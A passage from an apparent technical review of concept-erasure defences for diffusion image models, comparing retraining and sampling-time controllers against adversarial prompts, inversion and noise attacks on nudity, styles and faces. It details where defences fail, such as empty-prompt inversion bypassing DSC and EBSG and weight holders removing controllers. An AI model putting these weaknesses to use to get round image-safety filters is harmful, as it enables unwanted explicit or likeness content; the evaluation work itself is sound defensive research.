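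GEM lowered the nudity rate on Ring-A-Bell prompts from 63.9% to 28.8%, while EraseFlow lowered it to 42.5%. Both methods changed unrelated images by about the same amount, with an FID of just over 8 between images generated before and after erasure. GEM's effect on similar concepts varied. After GEM erased Albert Einstein, Flux still drew three other public figures recognisably in 83% of images, compared with 58% for EraseFlow. After GEM erased the cartoon character Son Goku, another character, Naruto, was recognisable in only 34% of images.

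The adversarial prompts came from searches against Stable Diffusion, so none targeted the erased Flux model. Grebe and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test deliberate circumvention.

### Which steps to train

Some defences concentrate on part of the sampling trajectory, but which part varies. In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) train the model on the early steps. They reason that sampling fixes the outline of an image first, so correcting an early prediction redirects everything after it.

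TRCE has two stages. The first edits the cross-attention layers in closed form, as UCE does, but targets the embedding that marks the end of the text and summarises the whole prompt. The second fine-tunes the self-attention layers and query matrices on latents from the first half of sampling. It moves the noise prediction towards the prediction for a safe prompt and away from the one for the unwanted prompt, and does the same with an empty prompt.

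The table gives the percentage of images with detected nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID compares each model's images with the unedited model's.

| Model | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.7 | 59.5 | 57.8 | – |
| Text edit only | 5.1 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Early-step training only | 13.9 | 26.8 | 35.0 | 11.0 |
| Both | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 12.1 |

Early-step training is a useful addition to the text edit but a weak defence by itself. Chen and colleagues explain that the prompt can still introduce the concept in later steps. The adversarial prompts came from existing collections, so prompts found by searching against the finished model might succeed more often.

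Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, argues for training the late steps. Early steps form shapes that many concepts share, so changing them can harm unrelated images, while later steps add the details that identify a particular object or style. TRACE reverses the guidance for the concept only after a chosen point, and also edits the cross-attention layers. Carter reports better erasure and image quality than MACE and EraseAnything on objects, faces, styles and explicit content.

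TRACE also has two theorems, but neither gives much assurance. The first states that if the edited layers treat the erased word exactly like a neutral word, the model generates the same image as it would for the neutral word. This assumes that only the erased word's embedding carries the concept, but Stable Diffusion's text encoder mixes information between words, so other embeddings carry it too. When Chen and colleagues edited only the keyword's embedding, adversarial prompts still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 10% when they edited the end-of-text embedding.

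The second theorem uses the size of the weight change to bound the harm to unrelated prompts. It assumes that the network's predictions change smoothly with its weights, which doesn't distinguish unrelated prompts from the erased one, "church". If the bound held, it would limit the change in the predictions for "church" just as tightly.

Two other methods take different positions. KSCU concentrates on intermediate steps, and SDErasure chooses the steps separately for each concept.

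The disagreement is partly about priorities, since TRCE's argument concerns redirecting the image and TRACE's concerns protecting other images. The best steps to edit also depend on the concept. In the two-image model from the theory section, whether the image becomes a church or a barn is mostly determined between noise levels 0.7 and 0.4. An edit confined to higher levels leaves most of the outcome to unedited steps, while an edit confined to lower levels has to change a church that has already formed. This interval shifts with how much the two images differ, which favours choosing the steps separately for each concept.

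A trajectory attack can start at a step that the training left out. Partial completion and ConceptAgent both give the model a partly formed image and skip some or all of the early steps that TRCE and GEM train. Training the later steps covers more of the states that follow the attack's starting point, but the model can still form the concept in the early steps.

Existing comparisons don't isolate the effect of which denoising steps are trained, because TRCE and TRACE also differ in their text edits and losses. A fair test would change only the trained interval and keep the data, the loss and the number of updates fixed. Each model would then complete partly denoised images from several starting steps, to check whether it can still produce the erased concept from any of them. Generating images of related concepts would show how much the training harms them.

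### Redirecting noisy pictures of the concept

Xiang, who also led the work on TINA+, developed VisualErase with colleagues. The method teaches the model to turn a noisy picture of the concept into a picture without it. Training pairs each picture with an edited copy. For a painting in Van Gogh's style, the copy is a realistic rendering of the same scene, and for a photo of Taylor Swift, it is the same photo with an invented face.

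Let $x_0$ be the latent of the original picture and $y_0$ that of the edited copy. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to $x_0$ to get $x_t$, then asks the network to predict

$$\epsilon'=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,y_0}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}}\,(x_0-y_0)$$

If it does, the sampler's estimate of the finished latent becomes $y_0$ instead of $x_0$. The loss uses this target twice, once with the picture's caption and once with an empty prompt. Another term keeps the model's predictions for noisy versions of the edited copies close to the original model's, to protect other images.

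In the second form of the equation, the correction to the noise estimate contains the same factor as in the discussion of ConceptAgent, so it is about 30 times larger near the end of sampling than near the start. The loss squares the correction, so nearly finished pictures count about 900 times as much as those near the start. Although VisualErase trains at many noise levels, this weighting makes it resemble late-step training.

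Xiang and colleagues tested the defence against six prompt attacks and TINA+. The table gives the percentage of cases in which three of these attacks recovered the concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Concept and model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, unedited | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 |
| Van Gogh, STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| Van Gogh, VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
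| Taylor Swift, unedited | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Taylor Swift, STEREO | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Taylor Swift, VisualErase | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The four Taylor Swift images behind the 8% don't resemble her, according to Xiang and colleagues, who blame the face detector.

Training with an empty prompt accounts for most of the resistance to TINA+. When training used only captions, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases, compared with 2% when training used only an empty prompt. Resistance also depends on which layers are trained. When Xiang and colleagues applied the full loss but trained only the cross-attention keys and values, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2% of cases and TINA+ in 46%. This is direct evidence that a model can resist a prompt attack but remain vulnerable to a trajectory attack.

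For nudity, the measured attack success rate depends on the detector. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged blurred or clothed figures, so they built a stricter test that combines it with a vision-language model. The table gives success rates under NudeNet alone and under the combined test.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk, strict | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | TINA+, strict | TINA+, NudeNet |
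|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.8 | 100.0 | 42.4 | 100.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.7 | 23.2 | 44.9 | 92.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 25.4 | 47.5 | 97.5 |
| VisualErase | 0.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 |

VisualErase resists UnlearnDiffAtk slightly less well than AdvUnlearn and STEREO when measured with NudeNet. Its advantage under TINA+ is large with either detector, so that finding is more reliable.

The strict test may miss some nudity. Its designers chose the thresholds on 83 labelled images and measured its accuracy on the same images. It found 15 of the 19 positive cases, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that detection rate runs from 54% to 94%.

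The small number of cases also makes the other results less certain. TINA+ failed in all 50 Van Gogh cases, but its true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

TINA+ is close to what VisualErase trains against. The attack runs a slightly noised picture of the concept through the model with an empty prompt, and the training corrects the model's predictions for noisy pictures of the concept, also with an empty prompt. Xiang and colleagues used no attack outputs in training, but they don't say whether the training pictures were separate from those that TINA+ tried to reproduce. An attack that reaches the concept by another route, such as classifier guidance or a surrogate object, would be a more independent test.

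An idealised deterministic sampler pairs each final latent with a starting noise, so VisualErase can't have eliminated every noise that leads to a Van Gogh picture. The strong corrections near the end of sampling probably mean that such a noise is now very unusual or hard to find. That would still be progress, because a sampler that draws its noise at random would rarely produce the style.

The retraining appears to do little damage to ordinary images. FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 for Van Gogh and to 15.5 for nudity, and the CLIP scores hardly changed. These measurements use general photo captions, so they wouldn't detect damage to other painters' styles or to faces similar to Taylor Swift's. Some images from the model retrained to erase nudity also contain a blur that looks like censorship. For tench, Xiang and colleagues give only example images, because the classifier labelled generic fish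 and fishing scenes as tench. This mislabelling may also have inflated the tench rates in tests of other methods.

### Training on seeds where the concept survives

A model that has erased a concept at some starting noises can still produce it at others. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *WEEDING OUT BAD SEEDS* with 200 nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated one image per prompt with a fixed seed, then 20 more with random seeds, and counted the images that the detector Open-NSFW2 scored above 0.5. For prompts whose fixed-seed image did not exceed this threshold, they also measured how often nudity appeared with other seeds.

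| Model | Fixed seed | Random seeds | Random seeds, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| EAP | 32.5 | 28.6 | 25 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| ACE | 14.0 | 12.3 | 4 |

(ACE, a different method from AC, trains predictions both with and without the prompt.) Komaei Koma and colleagues call the results a "safety illusion", because a model that passes with one seed can fail with another. But the overall rates are similar for the fixed seed and the random ones, so one seed gives a fair estimate of the average if there are enough prompts, though it is unreliable for judging a particular prompt. The highest rate they cite for an erasure method, 55%, comes from Forget-Me-Not, which barely reduces nudity at any seed.

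The failures also cluster by prompt. For ESD, prompts that had passed once failed with about 7% of other seeds. The overall average was 12.8%, so prompts that had failed once must have failed with about half of the other seeds.

Their defence, adaptive noise sampling, concentrates training on the seeds that fail. Ordinary erasure training draws starting noises at random, and many of them no longer lead to the concept. If one noise in 20 still produces a church, a batch of four contains no such noise 81% of the time, while a batch of 20 contains none only 36% of the time. Adaptive noise sampling therefore generates images from 20 noises, scores each with a classifier and trains on the four with the highest scores. In principle, it replaces the Gaussian distribution of starting noises with

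$$U_\theta(x_T\mid c)\propto\mathcal N(x_T;0,I)\,A_\theta(x_T,c)$$

where $A_\theta$ is the classifier's confidence that the image from $x_T$ shows the concept. The erasure loss itself doesn't change, so the technique works with any method that trains in repeated updates. Keeping only the top four makes the real procedure an approximation to this formula.

The table gives nudity rates before and after adding the technique to four methods. NudeNet scored the candidates during the adaptive training, and Open-NSFW2 again classified the images from random seeds.

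| Method | Random seeds | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8 → 5.0 | 45.7 → 35.6 | 76.4 → 23.3 |
| ACE | 12.3 → 1.5 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| EAP | 28.6 → 16.0 | 53.1 → 32.4 | 21.7 → 15.6 |
| Receler | 17.3 → 8.2 | 1.4 → 0.4 | 19.1 → 11.9 |

The leak rate fell for all four methods. Human annotators judged 2,000 images per model and also found less nudity with each method, although the fall was smaller for Receler, from 33.0% to 21.8%. On FLUX.1 [dev], the technique lowered EraseAnything's rate from 25.1% to 17.6%.

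Resistance to prompt attacks also improved, but unevenly. ESD gained most against UnlearnDiffAtk but still failed on more than a third of Ring-A-Bell images. For EAP, Ring-A-Bell succeeded more often than UnlearnDiffAtk, even though only UnlearnDiffAtk uses the model's weights. The UnlearnDiffAtk rates may therefore understate what a stronger search could achieve.

On other images, FID improved for ESD and Receler and worsened for ACE and EAP. In the object tests, Receler's accuracy on the classes it was meant to keep rose from 72.5% to 79.9%, but the share of images showing churches, which it was meant to erase, rose from 0.4% to 4.4%. For ACE, that share rose from 1.8% to 5.4%. The adaptive version of ACE used a quarter as many updates, so weaker training might explain its result. Training still took longer, for example 7.5 hours instead of 4.5 for ESD, because generating and scoring the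 candidates is slow.

Komaei Koma and colleagues used only ordinary random seeds in these experiments. They didn't search for a starting noise or change any intermediate state, and they present their results as a reduction in leaks, not a worst-case guarantee. For ESD, the lower leak rate raises the barrier from 2.1 to 3.0 nats, which adds little work for a directed search. Inversion, which starts from a picture, can also reach noises that 20 random candidates would almost never include.

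### A guarantee of independence

SCORE is a defence with a claimed theoretical guarantee. It aims to make the model's images statistically independent of the erased concept by minimising the mutual information between them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and is zero exactly when the two are independent.

The strength of such a guarantee depends first on what "the concept" means in the formula. If it means whether the prompt mentions a church, the mutual information can be zero without churches having been removed, as in a model that draws them in 5% of images whether or not the prompt mentions one.

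Mutual information is also an average over a chosen distribution of prompts and starting noises. An attacker who picks an unusual noise or changes the latent halfway through sampling reaches states outside that distribution, and a guarantee against trajectory attacks would have to cover those states.

Adversarial training measures leakage with a second network that tries to detect the concept. If that network fails, the images may contain no information about the concept, or the network may have missed it. The detector's success gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between the images and the concept, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The argument for a guarantee also requires the training to reach its optimum, which is hard to verify for a large network.

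Independent attacks would be more informative than the theorem, but the tests by Lu and colleagues and the experiments with TINA+ didn't include SCORE.

### Results by type of attack

The table gives the main results for each defence as percentages of cases or images in which the concept appeared. The figures come from tests with different concepts and detectors, so they can't be used to rank the defences. A dash means that the papers discussed here report no test of that combination. The STEREO results for noise injection, completion and classifier guidance are averages over objects and styles.

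| Defence | Prompt attacks | New random seeds | Noise injection | Completion after 5 / 10 steps | Inversion (TINA+) | Classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 2 to 44 (Van Gogh) | – | – | – | 68 (Van Gogh) | – |
| STEREO | 0 to 4 (Van Gogh) | – | 1.1 | 3.2 / 21.2 | 46 (Van Gogh) | 5.8 |
| EraseFlow | 33.9 (nudity) | – | – | – | – | – |
| GEM | 28.8 (nudity, prompts made for another model) | – | – | – | – | – |
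| TRCE | 0.7 to 2.0 (nudity, existing prompts) | – | – | – | – | – |
| VisualErase | 0 (Van Gogh) | – | – | – | 0 (Van Gogh) | – |
| ESD with adaptive noise sampling | 23.3 to 35.6 (nudity) | 5.0 (nudity) | – | – | – | – |

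## Tests of defences that intervene during sampling

Retraining sets a model's behaviour before anyone uses it, whereas a controller examines the latent during sampling and corrects the steps that follow. The controller can therefore respond to a trajectory that training never covered. It doesn't change the weights, so it protects the model only while it is running.

### Why feedback can help

Suppose an attack adds 0.2 to every step of the fifty-step random walk from the theory section, and the defender subtracts a fixed 0.1 per step. The average endpoint moves by 5. A feedback controller instead measures the walk's position and removes a tenth of it at each step. The average displacement $d$ then follows

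$$d_{k+1}=0.9\,d_k+0.2$$

and levels off at 2. If the attacker doubles the push to 0.4, the fixed correction leaves a displacement of 15, but feedback leaves only 4. The fixed correction does better only when the push is close to the expected size. At exactly 0.1 it cancels the push completely, while feedback leaves about 1.

An erased network also receives the current latent, so its corrections can vary with it. But training determines how the network responds, and it may respond badly to latents that were rare in training. A controller measures the error directly, regardless of its cause.

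A controller can detect a church by comparing the directions in which the user's prompt and the word "church" change the noise prediction at the current latent. In a latent of two numbers, if the prompt changes the prediction by $(3,4)$ and "church" changes it by $(4,3)$, their cosine similarity is 0.96, so the prompt is pushing the image towards a church. If the prompt changes it by $(-3,4)$ instead, the cosine similarity is 0. When the similarity is high, the controller can subtract the church direction from the guidance and add the direction for something harmless, such as a house.

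Feedback fails if this measurement does not detect the concept. It must also act early enough, because a small correction made after the critical window rarely changes the outcome.

### Disturbing the region that shows the concept

IRECE, the defence that Weng and colleagues propose, intervenes once, early in sampling. It uses the network's cross-attention to find which parts of the latent respond to the erased concept's name. A mask $M$ is 1 where the attention exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the method replaces the masked part with fresh noise $\xi$:

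$$x_t^*=(1-M)\odot x_t+M\odot\xi$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The erased model then continues from $x_t^*$. The latent is mostly noise at this early stage, so the replacement's noise level is close to what the network was trained to handle.

Weng and colleagues tested IRECE against the inversion attacks from their benchmark. The table gives the percentage of images showing the erased object, without and with IRECE.

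| Starting noise and prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 → 35.1 | 94.9 → 54.4 | 94.4 → 42.2 |
| Noise from the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3 → 29.0 | 95.2 → 54.7 | 79.0 → 37.9 |
| Noise from the unedited model, concept named | 39.5 → 32.1 | 34.7 → 25.7 | 28.0 → 21.1 |

The reductions are large, but every rate in the table is still higher than the same model's rate with an ordinary prompt and random noise. Results also vary widely by object. With noise from the erased model and an empty prompt, cars appeared in 63% of images for ESD and 82% for UCE, while trucks appeared in 9% and 27%.

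One possible reason is that IRECE leaves the surroundings in place, so the model has to fill a gap in a picture, as in the inpainting test by Lu and colleagues. In a street scene, the most natural fill may be another car. Adding the same amount of noise to a different part of the latent would show how much of the benefit comes from finding the concept rather than from general disruption.

Because IRECE acts at a single step, it wouldn't correct changes made to the latent after that step. An image-to-image tool that starts sampling later would skip the intervention unless the operator moved it to a later step.

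Weng and colleagues support their claim about image quality with example pictures, in which the background mostly survives. They don't report how much time the defence adds, but it is probably little, because the extra work happens in one step.

### Adjusting SLD and SAFREE to the current state

SAFREE is a defence that edits the prompt's representation before it reaches the image network. It finds the words whose embeddings lie close to a set of unwanted concepts and removes the part they share. If a unit vector $v$ represents a single concept, the embedding $p$ becomes

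$$p'=p-(p\cdot v)\,v$$

SAFREE also adjusts the model's attention during sampling. But it sets the strength of its filtering using only the prompt, so it can't change that strength in response to what appears in the latent.

SLD responds to the latent, but it uses a single description of unsafe content to determine what to detect, how to correct the image and how long to apply the correction. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that this works poorly when harmful and harmless features overlap. Its method, DSC, runs on top of SLD or SAFREE and determines these three things separately at each step.

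DSC considers candidate corrections $g$, each with a direction $h$ that represents what the image should keep. It compares them with evidence $d^-$ of unsafe content and evidence $d^+$ of the prompt's harmless content:

$$\pi=\frac{1+\cos(g,d^-)}{2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1+\cos(h,d^+)}{2},\qquad \eta=\max\big(0,\cos(g,h)\big)$$

A high $\pi$ means the correction matches the unsafe content, a high $\kappa$ means it is compatible with the rest of the prompt, and a high $\eta$ means it would also remove things worth keeping. DSC discards candidate corrections with a low $\kappa$, a high $\eta$ or too little coverage of the image, then picks the one with the highest $\pi$. If none remains, DSC adds no correction to SLD or SAFREE.

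One kind of candidate also removes some or all of the component of $g$ along $h$. For example, if $g=(3,4)$ and the image should keep whatever lies along $h=(1,0)$, removing the whole component leaves $(0,4)$. DSC gradually withdraws most of its correction over roughly the last quarter of sampling to protect image quality.

The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in which NudeNet found nudity. MMA-Diffusion is a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts that avoid explicit words. The FID and CLIP scores are for images generated from ordinary photo captions.

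| Model | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

DSC greatly improves both defences. FID also improves, but slightly lower CLIP scores suggest that images follow their captions a little less closely. On an H100 GPU, DSC increases SAFREE's time per image by about 3%, from 4.94 to 5.10 seconds.

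The reductions don't seem to come from fooling NudeNet. Five doctoral students labelled the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had produced them, and judged 15.3% unsafe for SLD with DSC and 13.1% for SAFREE with DSC, both slightly below NudeNet's rates.

Replacing any one of DSC's five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the MMA-Diffusion rate from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%. The largest rise came from replacing the stage that sets the correction's strength and timing.

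The tests used a stochastic sampler, so they include the ordinary randomness that increased leaks in Lu and colleagues' tests. But *Decoupled Safety Control* reports results only for existing prompt collections. It doesn't test a hand-made starting noise, a changed intermediate state or prompts optimised against DSC itself.

DSC's formulas suggest it would do nothing against inversion with an empty prompt. With SLD, $d^+$ is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, which is zero when the prompt is empty. That gives $\kappa=0.5$, below the required 0.8, so DSC would reject every candidate. The same would happen with SAFREE if filtering leaves an empty prompt unchanged. SLD's own correction could still act, because it doesn't depend on $\kappa$.

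### Guidance from examples

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* divides a broad concept into parts and pairs each one with a harmless alternative. To suppress churches, an operator might pair steeples with chimneys and stained glass with plain windows. The method, EBSG, uses example pictures to help locate parts that the prompt doesn't mention.

EBSG compares the prompt's direction with the concept's at each step, as in the example with two numbers. Once their cosine passes a threshold, the method stays active for the rest of sampling. It uses attention to assign each position in the latent to the part of the concept that matches best, then changes the guided noise estimate to

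$$\tilde\epsilon'=\tilde\epsilon+s\sum_f M_f\odot\big(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

Here $M_f$ is the mask for part $f$, $d_f^{\text{harm}}$ is the direction for that part, $d_f^{\text{safe}}$ is the direction for its alternative, and $s$ sets the strength. Positions with little sign of the concept receive only a small correction.

A vision-language model rated each image as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant. Irrelevant images are missing the subject itself, such as a picture without a person in a test for nudity. A detector that checks only for nudity would wrongly count these images as successes. RECE's model, for example, produced no full nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts, but 46% of its images were irrelevant. The vision-language model agreed with human ratings on 93% of 43 images in the sexual category.

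The table gives the percentage of images with full nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. P4D is another collection of adversarial prompts.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.1 | 50.6 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| ESD | 9.2 | 13.9 | 23.9 | 31.1 |
| SAFREE | 4.9 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| EBSG | 1.4 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 2.6 |

At most 1.4% of EBSG's images were irrelevant in any of the four tests, so it rarely succeeded by removing the person. These rates aren't comparable with those for DSC, because the raters and thresholds differ. SAFREE alone scores 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell in the EBSG tests and 27.8% in the DSC tests.

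EBSG also works with velocity predictors. On FLUX.1 [dev], it lowered the average share of fully unsafe images across seven categories of harmful content from 36.4% to 9.3%. This test did not compare EBSG with any other defence.

EBSG's main drawback is its speed, as it needs about 11 network evaluations per step, compared with two for ordinary guidance. On an RTX 3090, the unedited model took 2.63 seconds per image. EBSG took 14.0 seconds, 5.3 times as long, and SAFREE took 3.3 times as long as the unedited model. Reducing the sampling steps from 50 to 10 cut EBSG's time to 2.79 seconds, but the share of safe or partly unsafe images across the seven categories fell from 73.6% to 60.2%. The unedited model's share was 35.0% with 50 steps.

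For ordinary captions, EBSG changed images less than SAFREE but more than ESD. The FID between each method's images and the unedited model's was 6.3 for EBSG, 9.0 for SAFREE and 4.9 for ESD. EBSG lowered the CLIP score only from 0.268 to 0.263.

### EBSG's noise test

EBSG's evaluation also tests the controller while the trajectory is being disturbed. The test used 79 adversarial prompts, six noise strengths, 24 candidate images per prompt and three rules for selecting among the candidates. Full nudity appeared in 1.3% of cases under each rule.

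This is the closest counterpart to the noise injection experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which the erased concept returned far more often for UCE and ESD-x. The comparison is rough because their figures cover objects and art styles, but EBSG's low rate fits the idea that a controller can correct disturbances that a fixed edit misses.

If each rule selected one image per prompt, 1.3% is a single failure in 79, and the exact 95% interval reaches almost 7%. The three equal rates could come from the same difficult prompt, so they aren't three independent confirmations. A selection rule can also miss a failure, so the rate across all 1,896 candidates would be more informative.

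The paper notes that its test measures whether the concept is suppressed while the controller runs, not whether the model has lost it. EBSG leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still generate everything it could before when EBSG is removed. In Lu and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, however low the measured rate.

Random noise is also an easier test than a directed attack, because the prompt still pushes towards the concept and gives EBSG a direction to detect. The controller would never switch on against inversion with an empty prompt, because the prompt's direction would be zero and EBSG defines the cosine as zero in that case. An operator could avoid this by applying the correction at every step, but in EBSG's ablation that lowered the average safety rate from 73.6% to 63.8% and reduced the CLIP score. A detector that examines the latent might be a better solution.

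### Constricting barriers

The constricting-barrier method, proposed in February 2026, is designed to guarantee safety on every trajectory, rather than a low average failure rate. It uses a safety function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when a finished sample is acceptable. Noisy states don't have to meet this condition, so the method begins with a wide permitted region and tightens it during sampling.

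In a simple version, let time $\tau$ run from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), and let the sampler move with velocity $f(x,\tau)$ plus a correction $u$. The permitted region at time $\tau$ is where

$$b(x,\tau)=h(x)+r(\tau)\ge0$$

The allowance $r(\tau)$ shrinks to zero at $\tau=1$. At each step, the controller finds the smallest $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x,\tau)+u\big)+r'(\tau)\ge-k\,b(x,\tau)$$

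where $k$ is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which $b$ changes. The condition lets $b$ fall quickly far from the boundary but not at all on the boundary itself. When a correction is necessary, it points along $\nabla h$ and has the solution

$$u=\frac{\max\big(0,\;-\nabla h\cdot f-r'-k\,b\big)}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

For example, suppose the latent is a single number $x$ that must end at or below 1, so $h=1-x$. Without the controller, it would start at 0, move at a constant velocity of 2 and end at 2. With $r=1-\tau$ and $k=2$, the controller does nothing for the first sixth of sampling, then slows the latent, which ends at about 0.72.

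The guarantee follows because the condition makes $b$ shrink no faster than $e^{-k\tau}$. If $b$ starts at zero or above, it can't become negative, and since $b$ equals $h$ at the end, $h$ can't be negative there either. The argument doesn't depend on how likely the starting noise was, so it also covers noise that an attacker chose, provided the noise lies inside the initial region. The results for IRECE, DSC and EBSG don't give this kind of guarantee.

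The guarantee requires a smooth safety function whose gradient does not vanish where a correction is needed, and a controller that can apply as large a correction as necessary. The proof also treats time as continuous, while a real sampler takes finite steps and could overshoot a curved boundary. Fresh noise could also push the state across the boundary, so a stochastic sampler needs a different argument. If an attacker changes the latent partway through sampling, the guarantee continues to hold only if the new state is still inside the permitted region.

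### Why the guarantee doesn't cover "no church"

The barrier suits requirements that a formula can express exactly, such as a limit on an image's average brightness. "The image doesn't show a church" has no such formula, so $h$ would have to be a learned detector. The proof would then guarantee only the detector's score, and the image could still show a church that the detector missed.

Because the controller moves the latent along the detector's gradient, it could, like the optimiser in Zhu's audit, reach a latent that the detector scores as acceptable even though the image still shows a church. If the detector assigns nearly the same score to every noisy latent, its gradient gives little indication of which way to move the latent, and the required correction can become extremely large.

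In latent diffusion, a defence that limits the final latent may also fail to limit the decoded image. Many different latents decode to nearly the same picture, so blocking one region of latents may leave others that produce the same church.

The safety function could include the decoder, so that it tests the decoded image directly. If $D$ is the decoder and $g$ an exact test on images, then $h(x)=g(D(x))$ extends the guarantee to the image, provided that the combined function meets the smoothness and gradient conditions. This requires calculating gradients through the decoder. Alternatively, if a latent test $h$ never differs from the image test by more than $m$, requiring $h\ge m$ is enough. Such a limit is hard to prove for a learned concept, however, and even handling the decoder exactly wouldn't correct a detector's mistakes.

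### Who runs the sampler

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can enforce a controller, because users can't remove it from the sampling loop. Someone who has the weights can leave it out, as they can with SLD.

The table compares the measured rates with the controller on and off. The "off" rates are what someone with the weights would get by leaving the controller out, though in IRECE's case the model itself is still an erased one. The rows come from different tests, so they don't give a fair ranking of the methods.

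| Defence and test | On (provider) | Off (holder of the weights) | Cost in time | Effect on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRECE on ESD, objects, inverted noise | 35.1 | 92.9 | Not reported | Shown by examples only |
| DSC on SAFREE, nudity prompts | 2.5 to 16.7 | 79.7 to 96.2 | 3% more than SAFREE | CLIP 31.38 → 30.36 |
| EBSG, nudity prompts | 1.4 to 15.4 | 33.1 to 74.2 | 5.3 times the unedited model | CLIP 0.268 → 0.263 |

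The prompt tests of DSC and EBSG are the most relevant to a provider, because its users control the prompts. EBSG's noise test adds some assurance about unusual random draws, although users of a hosted service normally can't inject noise. IRECE's test matters mainly if the service accepts latents or lets users start from an image. Such a service should check that its controller covers the sampling steps still to run, since IRECE acts only once and DSC withdraws most of its correction near the end.

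None of these results shows that the defences protect released weights against a user who modifies the sampler. The barrier's guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it holds only if every step includes the correction. A developer who plans to release a model therefore has to rely on changes to the weights. A provider can combine such changes with a sampling defence, as IRECE does by running on an erased model, so that the erasure still offers some protection if the weights leak.
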